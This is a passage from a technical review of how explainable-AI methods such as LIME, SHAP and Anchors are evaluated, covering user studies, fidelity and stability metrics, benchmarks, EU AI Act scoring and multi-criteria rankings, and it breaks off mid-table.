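Rules helped more with mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear and the tree was slightly smaller, and weights helped more with wine. People who had learned rules did much worse when they could no longer see the tree. Their accuracy on mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9%, while people who had learned weights did about as well from memory. A bank that wants its staff to remember how a model works might therefore choose a different kind of explanation from a bank that prints one with every decision.

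These results apply to people who can already read such explanations, because a comprehension test excluded another 300 volunteers. They also concern global surrogates. The weights came from one linear model for all cases, not from LIME, so the study provides little evidence about LIME's local explanations.

### Does higher fidelity help people?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied fidelity directly. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined a simulated AI's decision. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the stretch that actually determined the decision. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the decision for 20 more. The data were artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

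People predicted less accurately with highlighting at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Their accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well above chance. A small advantage in a fidelity score may therefore make no difference to users. However, these percentages aren't directly comparable to LIME's scores, which measure agreement between predictions.

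Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so simulation is an incomplete test of understanding. People's own ratings are even less reliable, since they were related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

User studies are expensive, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley proposed in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) that multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could replace the participants. They adapted five published user studies of explanations, ran them on 14 models, and checked whether each model ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.65. Individual models' averages ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5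 mini.

Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because a language model can have very different scores from people and still rank the methods correctly. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ be the amounts by which the language model's scores differ from them. The order is sure to stay the same if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

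Suppose people score 64% with one method and 61% with another. If a language model scores 20 points higher than people with both, its scores put the methods in the same order. But if it scores 20 points higher with the first and 24 points higher with the second, its scores are 84% and 85%, which reverses the order.

This makes language models least reliable when the methods are nearly equal, which seems to be the case for LIME and SHAP. Kenny and colleagues found the most reliable rankings when the explanations differed in structure and had clearly different effects on people. Three of their five studies had only three conditions to rank. Half of all orders of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one, so a correlation of 0.5 from a single model is weak evidence.

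Performance also varied between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in studies of teaching and of relying on AI advice, but had a correlation of −0.5 in a study where people used explanations to improve a model. None of the five studies compared how well LIME, SHAP and Anchors helped people predict a model's behavior.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model can answer without using the explanation. If it can guess a loan decision from the application alone, it will score well with any explanation, even random weights. Kenny and colleagues recommend a control group with no explanation, which would reveal this. They present their approach as a complement to user studies and suggest using it to choose which methods to test on people.

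### Is any of the six methods easier to understand?

The user studies don't support Bodria and colleagues' general claim that rules suit ordinary users better than feature importance because of their logical structure. Trees beat weights on mushrooms but not on wine, and Anchors produced no significant improvement for Hase and Bansal's students. Logical structure is also unlikely to help when a rule has 142 conditions.

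LIME has the best direct evidence of the three local methods, with a significant gain on one tabular dataset and an advantage over SHAP once people saw additional examples. Both results come from fewer than 50 participants and are too weak to rate LIME as easier to understand in general. None of these user studies tested rule lists or partial dependence separately, so a high rating for either would be based on their apparent simplicity.

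## Why measurements of the same methods disagree

Two recent comparisons disagree on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez et al., 2025) measured how much explanations change between similar patients. For a neural network that predicts heart disease from 13 features, the average Lipschitz constant was 0.16 for LIME and 1.76 for SHAP. A lower value means higher stability, so LIME looked eleven times as stable. But *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability, the lowest possible score, and gave SHAP a 4.

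LIME's large advantage in the heart-disease result comes from one model and one dataset. Corrales and colleagues also tested a random forest that predicts whether thyroid cancer will return. On that model, LIME averaged 1.65 over 100 patients and SHAP averaged 1.97, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Anchors had the lowest average, at 1.49.

### New inputs or new random samples

The rest of the conflict arises because "stability" covers two different tests. Corrales and colleagues tested it by changing the input. Sovrano and colleagues define stability in the same way, but they justify LIME's low score by its random sampling, which makes its explanations vary between runs on the same input.

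The two tests can give opposite results on the loan model, which approves an applicant if (A and B) or C. In the first test, LIME is more stable if it counts all its altered versions equally. Apart from sampling noise, it then fits the same weights for every applicant (0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C), so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Exact Shapley values have a constant of about 0.51 for the applicant with all three advantages. SHAP is more stable in the second test, which repeats the calculation for the same applicant. If LIME draws 100 versions at random, each weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the exact Shapley values don't vary.

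SHAP can also score worse on a Lipschitz test because of the kind of number it reports. For a model that returns $2x$, where $x$ averages 0, LIME reports the slope, which is 2 at every input if LIME doesn't sort $x$ into bins. SHAP reports how far the feature moves the output from its average, which is $2x$, so it changes with the input. LIME's Lipschitz constant is 0 and SHAP's is 2, although both explanations are exact.

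Sampling noise can also affect the first test. If two patients are 0.1 apart and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between their weights has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Dividing by the distance gives 0.7, even if the model treats the patients identically. Using the same random seed for both patients largely removes the problem. Corrales and colleagues don't report their seeds, sampling settings or which SHAP algorithm they used, so we can't tell how much noise their figures contain.

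Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested repeated runs directly. They took 50 cases from each of four datasets and ran each method 50 times per case, with the same background data and number of samples for LIME and SHAP. They then estimated the distribution of each feature's scores across the runs and measured how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

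$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}.$$

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A method's score for a case is the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen distance. This score is how far down the ranking a reader can trust the order.

For random forests, SHAP had a higher $k$ than LIME in every case from the diabetes and customer-churn datasets. On a heart-disease dataset, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 36%, with ties counting for both. *ProfileXAI* ranked LIME above SHAP, also for heart disease, but with a different kind of model.

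SHAP's values for diabetes and churn were practically identical from run to run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large number of samples. With eight features, for example, there are only 254 feature sets besides the empty and full ones. KernelSHAP can evaluate all of them with a few thousand samples, which leaves no randomness if the background data stay the same.

However, a low $k$ doesn't always indicate a fault. A and B have equal Shapley values for the loan applicant with all three advantages, so no correct method can separate them, no matter how many samples it uses.

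Other studies compare whole rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME $R$ times on the same image and averages the rank correlation $\rho_s$ between every pair of runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho_s\bigl(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\bigr),$$

where $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of weights from run $a$. LIME can do well on this kind of test. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. That figure covers only the ten superpixels with the largest weights. Including the others would probably lower it, because small weights are more likely to change places.

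### Twenty metrics for three properties

Even when researchers agree on what to vary, they have many formulas to choose from. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built LATEC, a benchmark with 17 methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure fidelity, six measure stability and three measure explanation size. The methods, which include LIME and KernelSHAP, produce saliency maps that score the importance of each part of an image or 3D object. The benchmark covers three kinds of data, with three datasets and three neural networks for each kind. Some methods don't work with every network or kind of data, so it includes only 7,560 of the 9,180 possible combinations of method, metric, dataset and network.

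Metrics for the same property often ranked the methods differently. On images, a method that uses a network's attention weights ranked first of 17 methods on one fidelity metric and last on another. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a signal backwards through the network, ranked first on one fidelity metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten.

To see how common this was, Klein and colleagues compared the spread of each method's ranks across metrics with the spread of random ranks. For occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected for random rankings. For KernelSHAP and two related methods, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. KernelSHAP mostly ranked poorly, placing 13th or lower on images under nine of the eleven fidelity metrics.

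The three size metrics agreed almost completely, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure simplicity. Methods such as Grad-CAM highlight one smooth region, which looks simple, yet these metrics ranked several of them among the most complex. The metrics treat every pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other. One common size metric is the entropy of the map,

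$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total importance. A solid patch of 400 equally important pixels has an entropy of $\ln 400$, or about 6.0. Fifty pixels scattered across the image have an entropy of only 3.9, so the metric rates the scattered map as simpler. Agreement between metrics is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same fault.

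In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods and 17 metrics to models that classify documents, extract information from them or answer questions about them. For each pair of metrics, they calculated the rank correlation between the two metrics' rankings of the methods.

Five fidelity metrics correlated strongly with one another. All five hide parts of the document, using the same replacement values, and record how the output changes. Occlusion, which ranked best overall, also hides parts of the document and used the same values. Its high fidelity score may therefore partly reflect its similarity to the metrics.

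Two other fidelity metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, had no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity returns only 0 or 1, and it returned 0 most of the time. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except the two based on attention. Three of the size metrics had correlations of between 0.54 and 0.66 with one another, but effective complexity was almost unrelated to them. It runs the model to find how many features matter, whereas the other three use only the numbers in the explanation.

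*ProfileXAI* used three metrics, and two of them were infidelity and effective complexity. Infidelity changes the input by a random amount $I$ and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the attributions $e$ predict:

$$E_I\left[\Bigl(I^\top e - \bigl(f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

For the model $2x$ at $x = 3$, SHAP returns 6 and LIME returns 2. If the input changes by $I = 0.1$, the output changes by 0.2. Multiplying $I$ by LIME's weight gives 0.2, but multiplying it by SHAP's value gives 0.6, so SHAP gets a worse infidelity score even though its answer is correct. Corrales and colleagues found average infidelities of 0.30 for LIME and 0.36 for SHAP on the heart data, with standard deviations of about 0.4. They say they adapted the metric but don't explain how, so it is unclear whether this effect explains the difference. The difference is also small compared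 with the variation between patients.

### One metric with different settings

A single metric can also rank methods differently depending on its settings. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied tests that compare a saliency map with a region an expert has marked, such as a tumour. The expert's region can be an exact outline, its boundary, a box around it or a single point. In their terms, the soft version of the test uses all the numbers in the map, while the hard version keeps only the most important 10% of pixels and treats them as equal.

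Soft and hard scoring can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a tumour covers 10 pixels of a 100-pixel image. One map gives each tumour pixel 5% of the total importance and spreads the other 50% thinly over the background. Another gives 10% each to eight tumour pixels and two background pixels. The soft score is the share of importance inside the tumour, which is 50% for the first map and 80% for the second. The hard score is the share of the ten most important pixels that lie inside the tumour, which is 100% for the first map and 80% for the second.

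Karagoz and colleagues tested four methods on four datasets. For each method, they ranked the four ways of marking the region by how well the maps matched them, once with soft scores and once with hard ones. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table gives the average tau and the method with the highest average score across all four ways of marking the region.

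| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Best method, soft | Best method, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 2D shapes | 0.67 | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Artificial 3D shapes | 0.42 | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | −0.17 | Saliency | Saliency |

Tau compares rankings of the markings rather than of the methods, so the best method can stay the same even when tau is low. On the chest scans, the order of the markings was slightly closer to reversed than preserved, but the plain gradient method, Saliency, scored best both times. On the 3D shapes, however, Integrated Gradients went from the best average score to the worst.

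Scores also depend on the share of pixels that the hard version keeps. Karagoz and colleagues tried ten values between 1% and 100%. Scores hardly changed for a metric based only on whether the single most important pixel lies in the region, and changed the most for one based on the distance between the map and the region. They also stress that a good match between the map and the region doesn't establish that the map is faithful to the model. A model may recognise a scan by a label in the corner, and a correct saliency map would then miss the tumour.

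### A property of the model and the method together

Stability results may not carry over from one model to another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured how similar explanations were across repeated runs for two kinds of classifier, a neural network and XGBoost, on a range of datasets. LIME's stability scores for the two classifiers had a rank correlation of about 0.43, compared with about 0.88 for the method the paper proposes. LIME may therefore be stable on a dataset with one classifier but unstable on the same dataset with the other.

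Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that anyone who calls a model's explanations stable should name the explanation method. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, then compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts more of the network. They mainly measured the area highlighted in both maps as a fraction of the area highlighted in either. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected errors could not explain changes in the maps.

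| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal.

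The last two columns show the correlation between map values before and after fine-tuning. By this measure, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods. The metric therefore affects the ranking even more than the choice between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Part of the reason may be that overlap tends to be higher when the highlighted regions are large. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 90% of an image overlap by about 0.82 on average, while two that each highlight half overlap by about 0.33.

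This is also a third meaning of stability, since the model itself changes between the two maps. Fine-tuning can change which evidence a network uses, and a correct explanation should then change too. A high overlap could mean that the network kept using the same evidence or that the method failed to detect a change.

Elangovan and Ting discuss the objection that explanation methods should be expected to disagree because they measure different things. They largely accept it, and reply that this is why one method can't support a general claim. Their reply is convincing about how claims should be worded. But their recommendation to prefer networks that look stable with several methods needs more evidence than two closely related methods and three networks.

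Klein and colleagues reported more encouraging results in LATEC, where the ranking of methods usually changed little between datasets or networks, as long as the kind of data stayed the same. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the ranking of networks. All methods may become less stable on a new network yet keep their order, even if the order of the networks changes from one method to the next.

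The kind of data made a much larger difference. LIME had the worst average fidelity rank of 17 methods on images, and narrowly the best of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues point out that point clouds have fewer dimensions, and that on images LIME depends heavily on how the software divides the picture into patches. A bank should therefore be cautious about using image results to choose a method for its loan records.

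### Can known answers settle the matter?

Many of these disputes exist because nobody knows the correct explanation. A possible solution is to build artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this for images, time series and tables.

For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Removing a part and running the model again shows how much that part mattered. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered images were not unfamiliar to the model. For time series, they traced the outline of each bird and recorded its distance from the centre. For tables, they trained a neural network on three features between 0 and 1, with the label

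$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

They defined the true importance of a feature as the change in the network's output when that feature falls by 0.01. The table shows how closely each method matched the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they didn't test the method on that kind of data.

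| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

LIME was the worst of six methods on tables and the second best of five on time series. On images it was the worst by this measure, but it scored 0.932, the best result, on a measure of how well a map separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Several other methods scored close to 0.5, the score of a random map. So even when the right answer is known, a method's rank can depend on the choice of metric.

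It doesn't remove the need to choose a question either. The plain gradient is the slope of the output, and lowering a feature by 0.01 measures almost the same thing, so the gradient's score of 0.980 is close to guaranteed. SHAP compares the output with an average over the data, so its lower score shows mainly that it measures something different. With yes/no features, the corresponding test is to change one answer. Changing any one answer for the loan applicant with all three advantages wouldn't change the decision, so every true importance would be zero, and a method that credited her guarantor with the approval would score poorly.

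A more general objection is that the model may not have learned the rule behind the data. In the earlier example, where a stable job and a high income always occur together, a model could learn to use income even if the rule used the job. A benchmark based on the rule would then penalise an explanation that correctly named income.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make this distinction and criticise earlier benchmarks for taking the importances from the rule. They instead obtain the importances by changing the trained model's input, so the results describe the model even where it is wrong. This matters most for their time-series model, whose F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.63.

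The comparison also gave the methods unequal resources. On images and tables, LIME used 1,500 samples and KernelSHAP used 25. This hardly matters for tables, because three features have only eight possible subsets. An image has many more, so more samples might have improved KernelSHAP's score. On time series, KernelSHAP treated every time step, up to 1,251 of them, as a feature and used a small background set to save time. This configuration failed, scoring 0.007, but that doesn't mean Shapley values are unsuitable for time series.

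Artificial data are therefore useful for exposing failures and for testing one precise question. They can't show which method is best in general, because the result depends on which question someone chose to test.

### What to hold fixed and report

A useful comparison changes one thing at a time and reports the rest in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

| What to report | What can change if it differs |
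|---|---|
| Algorithm and software version | "SHAP" may mean KernelSHAP or either variant of TreeSHAP, which can give different values |
| Settings of the method | LIME's neighbourhood width changes the size of its weights and sometimes their order |
| Features, bins and image patches | The parts of the input that can receive a number |
| Computing budget | Sampling error, and so both fidelity and stability |
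| Background data | The size and even the sign of a Shapley value |
| Random seeds | The weights from a single run |
| Formula and settings of the metric | The ranking of the methods |
| Model and data | Whether the result applies to anyone else's case |

Data preparation can also make measurements disagree, even when it looks like a harmless detail. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which steps such as sorting ages into bins changed the importances from SHAP. This happened both when the researchers retrained the classifier on the binned data and when they kept the trained classifier and changed only its input.

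Methods with the same settings can make different numbers of model calls. With 2,000 samples each, LIME needs 2,000 calls, but KernelSHAP needs 200,000 if it has 100 background rows. Researchers comparing methods can fix either the number of samples or the number of calls, but they should state which they fixed and report both.

A comparison should report how much results vary between random seeds, as well as which seeds were used. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measures how much explanations vary between seeds and uses this as a noise floor for judging other changes. In the equal-weight loan example, the difference between two runs of LIME has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 100 versions and 0.01 with 5,000. If binning a feature moved a weight by 0.03, the change would stand out from this variation with 5,000 versions but not with 100.

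Elangovan and Ting want similar rules for medical devices. They propose that manufacturers name the explanation method when they apply for approval, and revalidate the device if they change the method. They also ask that papers on stability use at least two methods based on different mathematics.

Two tests that meet these requirements could resolve the conflict over heart disease. The first would explain the prediction for one patient with 50 different seeds, and the second would explain the predictions for similar patients with a single seed. Both would use the same network and the same number of model calls for LIME and SHAP, and would divide each change by the typical size of the method's values. The second test would first multiply each LIME weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For the model $2x$, this turns LIME's constant 2 into $2x$, which matches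 SHAP's contribution, and the apparent difference in stability disappears.

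## Combining several criteria into one ranking

A bank that has to choose an explanation method may want one ranking instead of four ratings. To produce a ranking, somebody has to decide which end of each criterion is better, how much each criterion counts and how to combine the ratings. The table collects the earlier ratings. The call counts are for one applicant and a model with 20 features, with the same settings as before.

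| Method and version | What the explanation states | Translucency | Portability | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or rule list as the model | The model's exact rules | Full, but trivially | Only itself, mainly tables | 0 |
| Tree or rule list as a surrogate | Rules that approximate the model | None | Any model, mainly tables | 15,000 |
| Partial dependence, standard calculation | A curve of the average output | None | Any model, tables only | 400,000 |
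| LIME | Weights that fit the model near one input | None | Any model that returns a number; tables, text, images | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP | Each feature's share of the gap to the average | None | Any model, preferably with a number; most data once someone chooses the units | 200,000 |
| TreeSHAP | Each feature's share of the gap to the average | High | Trees and their ensembles, tables only | 0 |
| Anchors | One rule that is almost always enough | None | Any classifier; tables, text, images | 5,800 |

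### Does any method dominate another?

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A user can reject a dominated method without choosing weights for the criteria. But this check only works for criteria on which methods can be ranked from worse to better, and expressive power and translucency are categories. Expressive power describes the form of an explanation, such as a curve or a rule, and neither form is better than the other. Translucency only records what access to the model a method uses.

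On the remaining criteria, portability and the number of calls, LIME dominates KernelSHAP because it has the same portability ratings and needs 5,000 calls instead of 200,000. A surrogate tree also dominates partial dependence. Neither result is a good reason to drop the dominated method. Partial dependence shows how the average output changes with income, which a surrogate tree doesn't, and KernelSHAP divides the gap between an output and the average among the features, which LIME doesn't. The result for KernelSHAP also depends on its settings. With one background row instead of 100, it needs 2,000 calls and dominates LIME.

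Dominance is more useful when a particular user is comparing methods that compute the same thing. KernelSHAP and the interventional version of TreeSHAP, for example, are designed to compute the same values. In general neither dominates, because KernelSHAP works with more types of model and TreeSHAP doesn't need to call the model. But TreeSHAP dominates for a bank that has only a tree ensemble, because the bank doesn't need KernelSHAP's portability.

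### Counting one fact twice

Suppose a bank scores KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP as 0 or 1 on three criteria. KernelSHAP gets 1 for needing no access to the model's internals, 1 for portability and 0 for speed. TreeSHAP gets 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, KernelSHAP ranks first with an average of 2/3, against 1/3 for TreeSHAP.

But KernelSHAP earns both of its points because it only queries the model. If the bank merges the two criteria into one, the methods tie at 1/2 each. If it instead treats high translucency as a merit, the scores for that criterion swap and TreeSHAP wins by 2/3 to 1/3. The ranking therefore depends on how the bank counts and scores the criteria.

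Sokol and Flach describe the same connection in their fact sheets. The two criteria can still diverge, as they do for Integrated Gradients and partial dependence, so a bank may want to record both, but it should avoid adding them together.

### Scoring ten methods for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. When an organisation uses a high-risk system to support a decision, Article 86 requires it to give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations". Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods on how well each could support this and other duties in the Act.

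The researchers chose methods cited by at least ten of 30 recent surveys, and scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the initial scores, which the researchers then checked against the literature, changing every one. They describe the results as indicators for choosing a method, not as proof of legal compliance.

For Article 86, five of the properties count, in three categories. Faithfulness covers whether the features an explanation names really matter ($a_1$) and whether the ones it omits really don't ($a_2$). Robustness covers stability ($a_3$) and resistance to manipulation ($a_4$), which counts half because the law requires it only in part. The last category, which they call complexity, consists of sparsity, or how few features the explanation contains ($a_5$). With each score divided by 5, the total is

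$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a_1+a_2}{2} + \frac{a_3+0.5\,a_4}{1.5} + a_5\right).$$

SHAP scores 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, which gives category scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 and a total of 0.80. Anchors comes second with 0.68. Sovrano and colleagues list RuleSHAP third with 0.67, but two other methods have the same score. Sovrano and colleagues exclude partial dependence because it doesn't explain individual decisions.

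RuleFit takes rules from many trees and gives each a weight, and RuleSHAP is a variant that uses SHAP values to choose the weights. CEM looks for features whose presence or absence is just enough for the prediction. DiCE looks for small changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. We calculated the last two columns of the table from the published scores.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Average | Geometric mean | TOPSIS |
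|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Individual conditional expectation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
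| Surrogate decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

### The same scores with a different average

An ordinary average lets a high score in one category fully offset a low score in another. Anchors gets the top score for sparsity, which makes up for its 0.33 for robustness. A geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalises uneven scores, so Anchors falls from second place to fifth.

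TOPSIS, a popular decision method, has the same effect. It imagines an ideal candidate with the best score on everything and a worst candidate with the worst score on everything. It then calculates the candidate's distance from the worst as a share of the sum of its two distances. Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, show why this depends on unevenness. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the two distances are, up to a constant factor,

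$$d_{\text{worst}} = \sqrt{m^2+s^2}, \qquad d_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{(1-m)^2+s^2}.$$

Uneven scores move a candidate further from both the ideal and the worst candidate. This helps Anchors if a user ranks only by distance from the worst candidate, which keeps it second, and hurts it if the user ranks only by closeness to the ideal, which puts it fifth.

The geometric mean also assumes that the scores have a meaningful zero. Dividing them by 5 gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks entirely. If the lowest score counts as 0 instead, the geometric mean for Anchors drops from 0.62 to 0.47, but Anchors still ranks fifth.

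SHAP comes first in every column, so its lead under Article 86 doesn't depend on the kind of average. That lead is also fairly insensitive to the category weights. If faithfulness and robustness share the remaining weight equally, Anchors overtakes SHAP only when sparsity gets more than 49%. Second place is much less secure, since RuleSHAP overtakes Anchors when the weight of sparsity falls from 33% to 31%.

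Sovrano and colleagues ran a sensitivity test, and the rankings didn't change. But the test varied only the legal weights, such as the half weight for resistance to manipulation. It left the three category weights equal and the scores fixed. They acknowledge that the test could not have changed anything for some duties, because every property in the category was mandatory and the adjustments cancelled out.

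The scores themselves are the larger source of uncertainty. Changing a method's sparsity score by one point changes its total by 0.067, six times the gap between Anchors and the three methods tied behind it. SHAP's high scores also depend partly on which version is scored. Sovrano and colleagues give it 5 for faithfulness based on exact values and note that KernelSHAP can be less faithful. If a heavily sampled KernelSHAP scored 1 for stability, as LIME does, its total would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

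### Ten decision methods and a vote

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), from the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, ranks explanation methods with ten decision methods and combines the rankings using a Borda count. The ten include a plain weighted sum, TOPSIS, and VIKOR, which also considers an explanation method's worst result on any single criterion. In a Borda count of three explanation methods, for example, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

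The researchers tried this on three tasks. For hateful images, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated the explanations in a questionnaire. The scores for diabetes and credit came from earlier benchmarks by other researchers.

| Task | Borda scores | Share of weight tests won |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful images | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME 98.5% |
| Predicting diabetes | TreeSHAP 19, KernelSHAP 6, LIME 5 | TreeSHAP 94.3% |
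| Scoring German credit | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, Integrated Gradients 2 | LIME 81.5%, SHAP 15% |

All ten decision methods ranked the three candidates for hateful images in the same order. This agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because they all used the same ratings and weights. If the questionnaire favoured LIME for some irrelevant reason, all ten rankings would reflect that bias.

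For hateful images, the researchers set the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs, which gave trustworthiness 0.476 and satisfaction 0.088. For the other two tasks they used CRITIC, a formula that calculates weights from the scores alone. Criterion $j$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\sigma_j \sum_k (1-r_{jk}),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$. The researchers call these weights objective, but they measure how much the candidates differ on a criterion, which may have little to do with what a doctor needs.

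CRITIC reduces double counting when two overlapping criteria are scored in the same direction, because their correlation is close to 1. But if a user scores both high translucency and high portability as merits, the correlation is negative, so CRITIC gives both criteria more weight even though they partly describe the same fact.

### What the stability figures measure

In the credit results, SHAP wins the vote easily, but LIME wins 81.5% of the tests with altered weights. The Košice researchers conclude that LIME is the more reliable choice. The way they altered the weights explains most of the difference between the two results.

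They added the same amount $\delta$ to every weight and rescaled them to add up to 1, using 20 values of $\delta$ between −0.4 and 0.4. A large positive $\delta$ makes the weights nearly equal. The credit task has 23 criteria, so equal weights would be 0.043 each. The original weights ran from about 0.025 to 0.105, but with $\delta = 0.4$ they all lie between 0.042 and 0.050.

Subtracting a large amount makes every weight negative. Their sum is then negative too, so the rescaled weights are positive again but in reverse order. In eight of the 20 settings, the criterion that started with the largest weight ends up with the smallest.

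In the published tables, SHAP came first in 18 of the 20 calculations with the two smallest changes, $\delta = \pm 0.021$, but in only 12 of the other 180, most of which used nearly equal weights. The 81.5% therefore mainly shows that LIME does better when all 23 criteria count about the same. A bank that has good reasons for its original weights should still prefer SHAP on these data.

The 98.5% and 94.3% figures have the same limitation, because adding the same amount to every weight tests only a single line through the possible weightings. For hateful images, no positive $\delta$ can make satisfaction count for more than usefulness, though another user could reasonably want that. A better test would draw weightings at random from the whole range. For a few criteria, one can also report the weight at which the winner changes, like the 49% for sparsity above.

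### Merging the explanations instead

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, used decision methods for a different purpose. They kept LIME, SHAP and Anchors and merged the three explanations of each prediction into one ranking of the features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each explanation into a ranking of the features.
2. Score each ranking for complexity, stability and faithfulness.
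3. Use TOPSIS or a similar method, with equal weights for the three criteria, to give each ranking an overall weight.
4. Combine the rankings, with more influence for those that have higher weights.

They tested this on random forests for five datasets, with only five or ten cases from each. The table shows the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), for ten cases from the German credit data.

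| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
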